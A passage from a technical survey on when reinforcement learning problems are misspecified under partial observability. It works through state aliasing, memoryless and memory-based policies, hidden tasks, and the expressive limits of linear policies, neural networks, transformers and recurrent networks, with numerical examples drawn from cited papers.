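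| an optimal action only | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The corridor in which the first and third cells look alike meets only the last condition, since the optimal returns from those cells are −3 and −1. Both actions in the middle cell give a reward of −1 and lead to a cell with the same input, so the Q-learning update gives them the same target. The agent therefore cannot learn to go left there, although a policy that does so is in Π. Jong and Stone give a small task in which the estimates are misleading. One action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 3, another earns 1 and leads to a state worth 1, and the two later states look alike. With Q-learning, the agent learns to choose the second action because its immediate reward is higher, and ends up with 2 instead of 3. The value estimates cause the failure in both tasks, and Walsh and colleagues remark that methods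 that search policies directly may still work.

### Approximate conditions

In practice, two states seldom have exactly the same best action values, and an engineer may be content with a group of states that share a *good* action. Suppose that each group has an action whose Q* is within δ of the best in every state of the group. A policy that takes these actions gives up at most δ at each step, so its total loss is at most

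δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1−γ)

If this is no larger than J* − τ, the problem is not misspecified.

In the two-state example, the bound is exact. With R = 1, the right action has a Q* of 10 and the wrong one has a Q* of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so δ is 2. A single mistake lowers the return by only 2 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But an aliased agent that always takes the same action can make the mistake at every step. From an unfavourable start, its return is then −10. The gap between this and the full-state return of 10 is 20, which equals the bound of 2/(1−0.9). A difference in Q* that looks minor at one step can therefore determine whether a problem is misspecified.

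Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove bounds of this type for agents that plan in the merged problem, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the Q* values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, the policy that is optimal in the merged problem loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in the original one. At γ = 0.9, this is 200ε. No return can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05, and it guarantees a loss of at most 1 only when ε is at most 0.005.

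The argument from shared actions gives a tighter limit on the loss of the best policy in Π. An action that is optimal in one state of a group is within 2ε of optimal in the others, so δ = 2ε and the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9. The limit for a policy found by planning in the merged problem has an additional factor of 1/(1−γ), because the action values in that problem can be wrong by up to ε/(1−γ).

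Engineers rarely know Q* before solving the task, so similarity of rewards and transition probabilities is an attractive criterion, but its guarantee is much weaker. For a task with 500 states and γ = 0.9, the bound that Abel and colleagues prove for this criterion is about 900,000ε. All these bounds are worst-case and give only sufficient conditions. A representation is safe if it meets one of them by a wide enough margin, but one that fails them all may still allow an optimal policy, as the corridor with identical first and third cells does.

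### How much randomness a memoryless policy needs

When aliasing does call for randomness, the number of states the agent confuses limits how much it needs. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (Montúfar and Rauh, 2017) proves that if at most k states can produce an observation, there is an optimal memoryless policy that randomises among at most k actions when it receives that observation. The result holds for discounted returns, and also for the average reward per step if every policy eventually visits all the states without cycling through them with a fixed period.

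The proof starts from any policy and changes its action probabilities at one observation. If k states share that observation, each with its own action values, the change does no harm as long as it doesn't lower the average action value in any of them. This gives k linear constraints on the new probabilities. The possible probability distributions over actions form a simplex, a generalised triangle with one corner for each action. By a geometric argument, some point that satisfies all k constraints lies on a face of the simplex with at most k corners, so it uses at most k actions. If k is 1, that face is a single corner and the agent can act deterministically at that observation. The agent therefore needs randomness only at ambiguous observations, however much aliasing there is elsewhere in the task.

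Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, derive the k = 1 case differently. They show that the expected discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If only the probabilities at one observation vary, the polynomials' degree is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. With one such state, the ratio has degree one and reaches its maximum at a policy that always takes the same action at that observation. The corridor's formula, −2(2−p)/(p(1−p)), has degree two and reaches its maximum at a value of p strictly between 0 and 1.

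The bound of k actions cannot be improved in general. In the example with ten states and one observation, the best memoryless policy needs all ten actions. The actions that the best memoryless policy uses need not be the ones the agent would choose if it could see the state, as in the example with the cautious third action.

Such bounds can reduce the number of policies an agent must search, which is useful because finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general. In the maze from *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, a policy has 30 free probabilities, but only two observations are ambiguous. By an earlier, looser version of the bound, a best policy needs randomness in at most six dimensions. The paper compares five families of policies, with 2, 11, 23, 29 and 30 parameters, each trained by policy gradient for 10,000 iterations. The 2-parameter family has to use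 the same action probabilities for every observation and performed very poorly. The 11-parameter family did better but was still too limited. The three largest could all express a nearly optimal policy, and the one with 23 parameters learned best. Restricting the policy class therefore helped only when the class still contained a good policy.

These theorems limit how complicated the best memoryless policy has to be, but they don't establish how good it is. In the two-state example, the simplest randomised policy, which chooses actions by flipping a fair coin, still earns nothing.

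### When an agent cannot do without memory

Researchers have long known that memory is *sufficient* for acting optimally under partial observability, because an agent can use it to keep a belief state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent without the relevant memory must perform badly.

The theorem concerns bets about the future. A *test* is a sequence of actions and an event that may follow, such as a particular observation. The agent bets on whether the event will occur, the environment carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if it was right. The bet does not affect what happens. The agent's memory M is any summary of its history of observations and actions, and its bet may depend on the history only through M. Regret is the proportional shortfall, 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest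 probability any bettor with the same history could achieve.

Now take two histories that end in the same observation. Suppose that the event has a probability of at least ½ + m after one of them and at most ½ − m after the other, for some margin m between 0 and ½. The correct bets are then opposite. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it bets that the event will occur with the same probability x each time. It is wrong with probability 1 − x after the first history and x after the second, and these always add up to 1. Nayebi shows that a wrong bet at margin m costs a regret of at least c(m) = 4m/(1+2m), so the average over the two histories is at least c(m)/2. If a fraction q of the pairs and tests in an evaluation are of this kind, then

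average regret ≥ q·c(m)/2

For example, suppose the event has a probability of 90% after one history and 10% after the other, so m = 0.4. An agent that remembers which history occurred succeeds 90% of the time. Without that memory, an agent succeeds 50% of the time on average, whatever x is, so its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44, which equals c(0.4)/2. If a quarter of the evaluation consists of such cases, the agent's average regret is at least 0.11.

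The bound holds for randomised policies and does not assume an optimal agent. Randomness helps in the corridor but not here, because the agent gets only one attempt at each bet and cannot try the other answer.

The theorem depends on specific assumptions. The environment is a finite POMDP, and the evaluation must include pairs of histories with the same last observation, along with tests on which the two histories call for opposite, fairly confident bets. The theorem imposes no requirement where the probabilities are close to one half or the better bet is the same after both histories. It also defines regret relative to a bettor with the same history, so the benchmark corresponds to J_H rather than J*, and the agent that guesses the colour of a face-down card has no regret in this sense. The result is about bets on observations, so applying it to an ordinary task requires showing that the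 task's rewards depend on the same predictions. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish situations that its goals never test.

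## Why no single policy may be best everywhere

In a Markov decision process, some policy is best from every state. A limited policy class Π may contain no such policy, but the problem is not misspecified if Π still contains a policy whose return from the start distribution reaches τ. Conversely, if Π contains only one policy, that policy is the best in Π from every state, even if its return from the start distribution is below τ.

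### Two ways for values to conflict

Singh and colleagues give an example in which no memoryless policy is best from every state. The agent repeats a three-step loop. From an entrance state, it moves to state a or state b with equal probability. These two states look the same to the agent, and in both it must choose action A or B. In state a, A gives a reward of 100 and B gives -100, and in state b these rewards are swapped. The agent then returns to the entrance through another state. There are no other rewards.

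If the agent chooses A with probability q, its expected return is 100(2q − 1) starting from a and −100(2q − 1) starting from b. Later rounds add nothing on average, because a and b are equally likely each time and their payoffs cancel. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

| Start | Sees the state | Always A | Fair coin | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 369 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| b | 369 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
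| entrance | 332 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any policy change that raises the return from a lowers the return from b by the same amount. Whether the problem is misspecified therefore depends on the start distribution, even if the sensors, policy class and rewards stay the same. Suppose the task starts in a with probability w and otherwise in b. The best memoryless return is then 100 × |2w − 1|. If τ is 50, the problem is misspecified only when w is between 0.25 and 0.75.

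In a second example, the conflict is between observations rather than states. The loop again has three steps, but now the agent makes its only choice at the entrance, which it can recognise. Action A earns 100 and leads to state a, where the agent loses 100. Action B loses 100 and leads to state b, where the agent gains 100. States a and b look alike to the agent.

To compare policies by what the agent can observe, Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation X as

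V^π(X) = Σₛ P^π(s|X) V^π(s)

where P^π(s|X) is the long-run probability that the true state is s when the agent observes X. With γ = 0.9, always choosing A gives the entrance a value of 36.9 and the ambiguous observation a value of −70.1. Always choosing B reverses both signs. No policy maximises the two values together.

Yet always choosing A is the best policy from every true state. Compared with always choosing B, it raises the value of a from −129.9 to −70.1 and the value of b from 70.1 to 129.9. But the value of the observation falls, because the agent is now always in a instead of b when it receives that observation. Changing the policy changes both the values of the states and how often the agent is in each state when it receives a given observation, and the second effect can outweigh the first. So a fall in an observation's value does not show that the policy has become worse.

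### Choosing the weights

To rank policies that are each better from different states, one has to combine the values into a single number. J(π) does this with the start distribution. Singh and colleagues object that in a task that never ends, this gives undue attention to the starting observation. Their alternative is to weight each observation by how often the agent encounters it in the long run, P^π(X). They prove that

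Σ_X P^π(X) V^π(X) = ρ(π)/(1 − γ)

where ρ(π) is the average reward per step. The proof averages the Bellman equation over the states that the agent visits in the long run. The average immediate reward is ρ(π). The next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one, so its average value is the same too. If D is that average, then D = ρ(π) + γD, which gives the result.

The discount factor therefore does not affect how policies rank. In Sutton and Barto's choice between left and right, an agent with γ = 0 prefers left at the decision point, where left earns 1 and right earns 0. But on the way back, left earns 0 and right earns 2. Averaged over both points, left scores 0.5 and right scores 1, so right ranks higher even with γ = 0. Sutton and Barto conclude that with function approximation, discounting has no role in defining a continuing problem and is only a setting of the learning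 algorithm.

Singh and colleagues recommend average reward for problems with hidden state. It is a single bounded number, and it does not depend on where the agent starts, provided that every policy eventually leads the agent through the same states from any start. It also requires no judgement about which observations matter. However, rewards received only once do not affect it. In the second loop, every policy has an average reward of 0, even though A returns 36.9 from the entrance and B returns −36.9. That difference matters to someone who will run the system briefly from a known start. For tasks that end and begin again, the start distribution is the natural way to weight states.

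Using average reward doesn't close the approximation gap either. In the first loop, every memoryless policy averages 0 per step and an agent that sees the state averages 33.3, so the problem is misspecified for any positive τ up to 33.3. Singh and colleagues call their definition of an optimal policy "somewhat arbitrary" because they consider only memoryless policies with fixed probabilities, and do so solely to save computation.

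### Local improvements that lower the return

The conflict between states also undermines a standard way of improving policies. In an MDP, the *policy improvement theorem* guarantees that if an agent switches to actions with a higher Q^π in any number of states at once, its value does not fall in any state. Sutton and Barto attribute the problem with discounting to the loss of this theorem under function approximation, where a change that improves the value of one state may no longer improve the policy overall. They add that the guarantee is also missing for average reward and for tasks that end.

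Two changes that each improve a policy can make it worse when combined. In a two-step task, an agent chooses A or B twice, and at the second step it cannot tell what it chose at the first. The rewards are 1 for A then A, 2 for A then B, 3 for B then A, and 0 for B then B. If the agent currently chooses A both times, switching only the first choice to B raises the reward from 1 to 3, and switching only the second raises it to 2. Switching both lowers it to 0.

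van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, recover part of the guarantee for tasks of fixed length. Their method changes the policy at one time step, then recalculates what the change has affected before moving to another. The affected quantities are the probabilities of the hidden states at later steps and the action values at earlier ones. With a fixed start distribution, the expected return never falls. The method stops at a policy that no change at a single step can improve, but this need not be the best memoryless policy. In the two-step task, an agent that updates the second step first gets 2 and is then stuck, while one that updates the first step first gets 3.

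### One policy for several hidden tasks

A designer may want one policy to serve several tasks without telling the agent which task it is facing. The tasks share their states and actions but differ in their dynamics or rewards, and the task stays fixed during an episode. *MATE* (2026) describes this setting as a special case of a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the task's identity. The best policy therefore needs only the current state and the agent's belief about the task.

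Suppose an agent has ten steps and two levers, and is equally likely to face either of two tasks. In one task, the left lever gives a reward of 1 per pull and the right lever gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. A memoryless policy that pulls the left lever with probability p earns an average of 10p in the first task and 10(1 − p) in the second, so its average across the two tasks is 5 whatever p is. An agent that remembers the result of its first pull can earn an average of 0.5 on that pull and 1 on each of the other nine, for an average total of 9.5.

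| Policy | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always left | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| fair coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| left first, then the lever that pays | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| random first, then the lever that pays | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| knows the task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each task is trivial on its own, and Π contains a perfect policy for each. But with τ = 8, the combined problem is misspecified for memoryless policies, though not for policies that can remember one result. With τ = 9.8, memory is not enough, and the agent needs to know the task from the start.

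How quickly memory helps depends on how much each step reveals. One pull is decisive here, but other problems take more steps. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) describes a game in which a deck contains two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player has to guess which card is duplicated. Each drawn card goes back into the deck. A player who guesses after one draw is right with probability 2/3. More draws can bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1, but never to exactly 1, because any finite run of draws can mislead. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) considers a deck with one card missing. A player who keeps drawing until 51 different cards have appeared can name the missing card with certainty, but has to remember which cards have come up.

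*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) divides families of hidden tasks into two types. A family is *overlapping* if a single memoryless policy can come arbitrarily close to the best return in every task. It is *non-overlapping* if every memoryless policy falls short of the best return by at least some fixed amount in at least one task. The paper's main example of a non-overlapping family is a hidden switch that reverses the effect of every action.

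For such a switch, they prove a limit on the average return. Let −π be the policy that takes the opposite action wherever π acts. Running π with the controls reversed gives the same return as running −π with normal controls. The average return of π over the two settings is therefore

½[J(π) + J(−π)]

with both returns measured under normal controls. It can be high only if a policy and its opposite both do well in the same environment. With the levers, J(π) + J(−π) is always 10, which gives the average of 5. In a task where the agent has to reach a goal, a policy that moves towards the goal usually has an opposite that moves away from it.

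Benad and colleagues tested several agents on simulated control tasks, including a balancing pole, a running cheetah and a robot arm. They rescaled the returns so that 0 and 1 mark fixed bounds for each environment.

| Agent | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| memoryless, trained across many tasks | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| recurrent network, which has memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| receives the task's identity as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
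| Benad and colleagues' method | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Their method infers the task from recent transitions and uses the result to set some of the policy's weights. On the non-overlapping tasks, the recurrent network did almost as well as an agent that was told the task, while the memoryless agent did far worse. We would expect this if no good memoryless policy exists, but it is not independent proof, because Benad and colleagues classified the tasks partly by how well strong memoryless agents performed on them. The score of 0.41 also reflects only what one training method found.

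### Average case and worst case

A policy can do well on average over tasks, or over episodes, and still fail completely in some of them. If the left lever gives the reward in 90% of episodes, always pulling it passes a threshold of 8 on average. But if a user needs at least 8 in both tasks, the problem is misspecified, because no memoryless policy earns more than 5 in its worse task.

A policy with memory can also meet one standard and fail the other. With equally likely tasks and τ = 9.2, an agent that always tries the left lever first meets the average standard with 9.5, but gets only 9, which is below τ, when the right lever gives the reward. An agent that chooses its first lever at random has an expected return of 9.5 in each task, so it meets both standards.

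Requiring a high average success rate is nearly the same as requiring a high success rate in every task when the required rate is close to 1, as Bordais and Raskin show. Suppose each task occurs with probability at least d, and a policy's average probability of failure is at most dε. Its probability of failing in any particular task is then at most ε, because a higher one would by itself push the average above dε. With d = 0.1, an average success rate of 99.5% guarantees at least 95% in each task.

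Below that level, the link depends on what the policy can remember. For goals that an agent either achieves or misses, Bordais and Raskin prove a result about policies that can use the whole history. The best worst-case success rate equals the lowest value that the best average success rate can take as the probabilities of the tasks vary. The levers follow the same pattern. If the left lever gives the reward with probability w, the best average is 9 plus the larger of w and 1 − w. This is lowest at w = ½, where it equals the worst-case optimum of 9.5.

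The equality can fail for memoryless policies. Suppose an agent acts twice without observing anything. In one task it earns 1 if it chooses A both times, and in the other it earns 1 if it chooses B both times. Either always choosing A or always choosing B earns at least ½ on average, whatever the probabilities of the tasks. But a memoryless policy that chooses A with probability p at the first step and q at the second earns pq in one task and (1 − p)(1 − q) in the other, and the smaller of these is at most ¼. With τ = 0.4, the problem is therefore acceptable on average for every weighting of the tasks but misspecified in the worst case.

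An agent could earn ½ in both tasks by tossing a coin once and sticking to the result, but it would have to remember the toss. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the fact that choosing randomly between two memoryless policies does not always give a memoryless policy. Memory can therefore be useful even when the agent learns nothing about its environment. Bovy and colleagues prove that, for agents that observe nothing, one memory state per possible environment is enough to achieve the best worst-case return.

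Their results also show that the worst-case question is computationally harder. They consider fixed-length tasks and memoryless policies that may also use the time step. For a single POMDP, deciding whether such a policy reaches a threshold is NP-complete, and searching deterministic policies is enough. With several possible environments, the best policy may need randomness, and the question becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

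A worst-case standard can matter even when the possible environments are similar. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) notes that the best policy for one model may perform poorly on a slightly altered one. It trains limited-memory policies against the worst model in a set.

### New situations as hidden tasks

An agent can face a hidden task even when its observations contain the whole state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that train on a limited number of situations and then act in new ones. The training data are usually consistent with many environments, and the agent does not know which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*. Its hidden state is the identity of the true environment, and each possible environment has the probability the agent should assign to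 it after training. If the prior beliefs are correct, a policy's return in this POMDP equals its expected return in new situations.

One example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the zoos used for training, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is better, although it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

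Ghosh and colleagues used a deep-network version of Q-learning to train an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent had up to 20 guesses per picture and lost 1 point for each wrong one. After training on 10,000 images, it either named a new image correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer. Two modified agents performed equally well in training but did better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

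Suppose only two labels are plausible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Always guessing the likelier one averages 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that when there is no limit on guesses, the best memoryless policy chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. Here it chooses the likelier label two thirds of the time and averages about 0.8 wrong guesses, compared with 0.2 for an agent that remembers its first guess.

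A policy that is optimal in nearly every possible environment can still be a poor choice overall. In another example, an action earns 1 per step in one environment and loses c per step in the other, while doing nothing earns 0. If the harmful environment has a probability of 1% and c is 199, always taking the action is optimal with 99% probability but loses an average of 1 per step. Choosing between acting and doing nothing with equal probability loses half as much.

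In the clothing task, unlike in a misspecified problem, a memoryless policy could name every image correctly, and a large enough network could express that policy. The agent falls short because its training data do not identify that policy, so more data would reduce the shortfall. With the two levers, the agent's input does not indicate which task it faces, so a memoryless agent would still average 5 after unlimited training.

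When data are limited, a better choice of memoryless policy can still help. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different samples of the training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them into one randomised policy. They tested it on four video games with 200 training levels each. It scored higher on new levels than a standard policy-gradient method in three of the games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard method's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, but the combined policy avoided this decline.

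## When the input is sufficient but the policy class cannot use it

Even an agent that has all the information it needs, unlike an aliased one, can be unable to act on it, because no setting of its policy's weights turns that information into the right actions. The ventilation controller was a mild case, since the best linear rule went wrong in only one of eight situations. In a task that requires several right decisions in a row, the same limitation can leave an agent doing no better than guessing.

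### Four rooms and a linear policy

An agent walks through four rooms in a fixed order. In each room it observes two binary features, x₁ and x₂. Their values across the four rooms are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so each room has a different input. The right action is 1 if the features differ and 0 if they are equal. A wrong action ends the episode with a return of 0, and passing all four rooms gives a return of 1, without discounting. A policy stored as a table with four entries passes every time, so J* = 1.

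A deterministic linear policy chooses action 1 when z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. To pass all the rooms, its weights would have to satisfy the same four inequalities as the ventilation controller's, and those inequalities contradict one another. Every such policy therefore makes a mistake in at least one room, which ends the episode with a return of 0.

A stochastic policy might do better. Suppose the agent chooses action 1 with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the logistic sigmoid, and action 0 with probability 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). Its probability of acting correctly in each room is then σ(u), with u as follows.

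| Room | Right action | u |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −b |
| (0,1) | 1 | w₂ + b |
| (1,0) | 1 | w₁ + b |
| (1,1) | 0 | −w₁ − w₂ − b |

The four values of u add up to 0 whatever the weights are. The return is the product of the four probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the four values of log σ(u). The function log σ is concave, because its second derivative, −σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), is always negative. The average of a concave function over several points is at most its value at their average, which here is u = 0. Hence

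¼ log J(π) ≤ log σ(0) = log ½

and J(π) ≤ (½)⁴ = 1/16.

Equality holds only when all four values of u are 0. All the weights are then 0, so the agent ignores its features and flips a fair coin in every room. Any use of the features lowers the return. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and b = −1, the agent is right 73% of the time in each of the first three rooms but only 5% of the time in the last, and its return falls from 0.0625 to 0.019. The problem is misspecified for any τ with 1/16 < τ ≤ 1.

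The policy class and the reward together cause the low return. If each room gave a reward of ¼ for a right action and the agent could continue after a mistake, a linear policy could get a return of ¾.

Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature fixes the problem. With z = 20(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½), the agent passes all four rooms with probability 0.9998. A neural network with two hidden units also works using only the original two features, since max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when the features differ and 0 when they are equal.

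The same proof covers larger versions of the task, with n binary features, 2ⁿ rooms and a right action that depends on whether the number of ones is odd. The values of u still add up to 0, even if the engineer adds every product of up to n − 1 features, so the return is at most ½ to the power 2ⁿ. With three features and all their pairwise products, for example, the agent passes all eight rooms with probability at most 1/256 unless the engineer also adds the product of all three features.

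### Tasks that need very large networks

Two hidden units are few, but in some tasks the number of units a good policy needs grows exponentially. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs such a task, in which the state is a single number s between 0 and 1 and the agent sees it exactly. Let H = 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. Action 0 moves the agent to 2s, and action 1 moves it to 2s + 2⁻ᴴ, dropping the whole-number part in both cases. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least ½, and action 1 carries a small penalty.

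When s is written in binary, doubling it shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the first one. The reward is the first digit of s. Action 1 also flips the digit that has just moved into place H. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, turning a 0 into a 1 lowers the immediate reward by about 0.08 but brings a reward of 1 ten steps later, when that digit reaches the front. The later reward has a discounted value of 0.35, so the best policy is to choose action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0.

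That digit alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases, so the policy divides the interval into 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or 2,048 when H is 10. A network with one hidden layer of d rectified linear units, the most common kind, computes a function of s with at most d + 1 straight pieces, each of which can cross zero at most once. The network therefore needs about 2,000 units to express the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 and more than 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99.

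Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy that reaches only 92% of J* must have a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. If the number of layers is fixed and their width grows only polynomially with H, the problem is therefore misspecified at this threshold τ once H is large enough. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions. It does not cover networks whose depth grows with H, which can be much smaller because H layers of d units can produce up to (d+1)ᴴ pieces. The complicated policy also adds only modestly to the return. At γ = 0.9, J* is about 6.36, and an agent that always chooses action 0 gets 5, or 79% of J*.

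Dong and colleagues then generated 1,000 random tasks, each with a horizon of ten steps and dynamics of at most four straight pieces. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated tasks by a second method, designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. On one task, whose optimal policy had 765 pieces, deep Q-learning did not come close to the best return even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. They attribute the failure to a lack of expressiveness. But a layer of that width has more than enough units to represent a policy with 765 pieces, though too few for the optimal value function, which had about 40,000. The experiment therefore does not show that the policy class lacked a good policy.

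When the agent used a learned model of the dynamics to look three steps ahead before each action, it came close to the best return with the same kind of network. Looking ahead enlarges Π because the agent's action then depends on the lookahead computation as well as the network's output.

Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic tasks of this kind and found none. On simulated humanoids, robot arms and a hand that turns a cube, large enough networks matched the best known performance. Network size can still matter a great deal. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), a simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network throws itself towards its goal, while one with 16 layers walks there upright. In a maze, a 64-layer agent collapses at a wall that a 256-layer agent vaults. But deeper networks may also be easier to train, so these results do not show that the shallow networks could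 not represent a walking policy.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) derives a lower bound from computational complexity instead of counting pieces. In its task, the state contains a logical formula with n variables. The agent first chooses whether to give up, for a reward of 0.5, or to try. If it tries, it sets the variables to true or false one at a time and earns 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. A small network can predict the transitions and rewards, because it only has to copy values and check a formula. But trying is the right choice only if some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, so most computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm solves every case.

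The proof uses TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve, where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. An ordinary network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no such network can express the optimal first action for every n.

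That result is about the exact optimum, a much stricter standard than most users have. An agent that always gives up earns 0.5 on every formula, so the problem is not misspecified at τ = 0.5. At a higher threshold, whether the problem is misspecified depends on how often the task begins with a formula on which the network errs, and the theorem gives no lower bound on that frequency.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

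An agent that receives its whole history of observations and actions has all the information it can get, but its network still has to compute the current state from that history. A *recurrent* network reads the history one step at a time and updates a memory. A *transformer* processes all the steps in parallel through a fixed number of layers, each of which uses *attention*, a weighted average over the steps so far. The parallel processing makes transformers fast to train, but the fixed number of layers limits how many computations they can perform in sequence.

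In *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) turn this limit into a result about policies. Their agent sees one symbol per step. When an end marker appears, it must accept or reject the string, and it earns 1 if it is right. The correct answers follow a *regular language*, a rule that a machine with finitely many internal states can apply by reading the symbols in order. For the language PARITY, the agent should accept if the number of ones is even, so it needs to remember only one bit. SYM(5) can be pictured as a ball that starts in the first of five positions. The symbol 0 moves the ball one place around the circle of five. The symbol 1 moves it one place around the first four, or leaves it where it is if it is in the fifth. The agent should accept if the ball ends where it started.

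The theorem about SYM(5) assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. It also assumes that the transformer has fixed depth, polynomial width and numbers with only logarithmically many bits. For any such limits, there is a string length at which no transformer within them acts optimally on every string. As with 3-SAT, the theorem rules out only perfect play. On long strings the ball is about equally likely to be in any of the five positions, so an agent that always rejects is right about 80% of the time.

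For PARITY, Lu and colleagues prove a different theorem, which does not depend on precision or on a conjecture about circuits. With fixed weights, changing one of a string's n symbols alters a transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by n, but it always reverses the right answer. If the action probabilities vary smoothly with that output, the agent accepts the original and changed strings with almost the same probability, so its chances of being right on the two add up to almost 1. Every string can be paired with another in this way, so the average success rate approaches ½ as the strings get longer. The argument does not apply to a policy that always takes the action with the larger output, because a tiny difference can then reverse its choice. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer for PARITY exists in that case.

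They also trained three agents on strings of up to 25 symbols. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, performed best as the strings grew longer, followed by a recurrent network with a linear update and then a transformer. Enlarging the transformer hardly helped on SYM(5). But 25 symbols are too few for the theorem to explain the result by itself. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer can recognise any regular language on strings of up to n symbols if it has 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. The standard transformer in the experiment had two layers, while this formula gives 25 for 25 symbols, 45 for a thousand and 85 for a million.

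Lu and colleagues found a similar ranking on eight tasks in which a simulated robot observes either its positions or its velocities, but not both. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, the linear recurrent network averaged 88, the LSTM 75 and the transformer 39. When the robots observed everything, all three averaged between 135 and 140, so the transformer's low score came from the hidden variables. However, a transformer can easily express a velocity estimate based on the last two positions, so the difference in scores may have more to do with training than with what each network can express.

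Recurrent networks are also limited, because a memory of fixed size cannot store an unlimited number of facts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues for combining them with transformers, because transformers can recall such facts and recurrent networks can track states. In a long-corridor task where the agent had to remember a signal from the start, Lu and colleagues' transformer solved the longest version, but both recurrent networks failed.

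Some recurrent networks also cannot track certain states, however long they train. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that update each number in their memory separately, by multiplying it by one number and adding another. With a single layer and finite precision, such a network can track a set of reversible operations only if their order does not matter. Intuitively, this is because a product of numbers is the same in any order, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the additions do not remove the limit. The network can therefore add numbers modulo 60 but cannot track swaps among three variables. If x, y and z hold 0, 1 and 2, swapping x with y and then y with z leaves 1 in x, while the reverse order leaves 2.

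A second layer makes the three-variable task possible. The first layer records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and the second tracks a rotation whose direction depends on that record. With five variables, no number of layers is enough. Unlike the theorem about SYM(5), this result does not rely on an unproved assumption about circuits.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels, which correspond to kinds of assignment in a computer program. The table shows the levels at which each architecture can express every task. The averaging transformer is an idealised model that attends equally to all steps tied for the highest score, and Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent architecture with a linear update.

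| Kind of update | Example | Transformer with fixed precision | Averaging transformer with logarithmic precision | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set a variable once | let x = 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| replace its value | x = 4, later x = 2 | no | yes | yes |
| change it using its own value | x = x + 5 | no | yes | yes |
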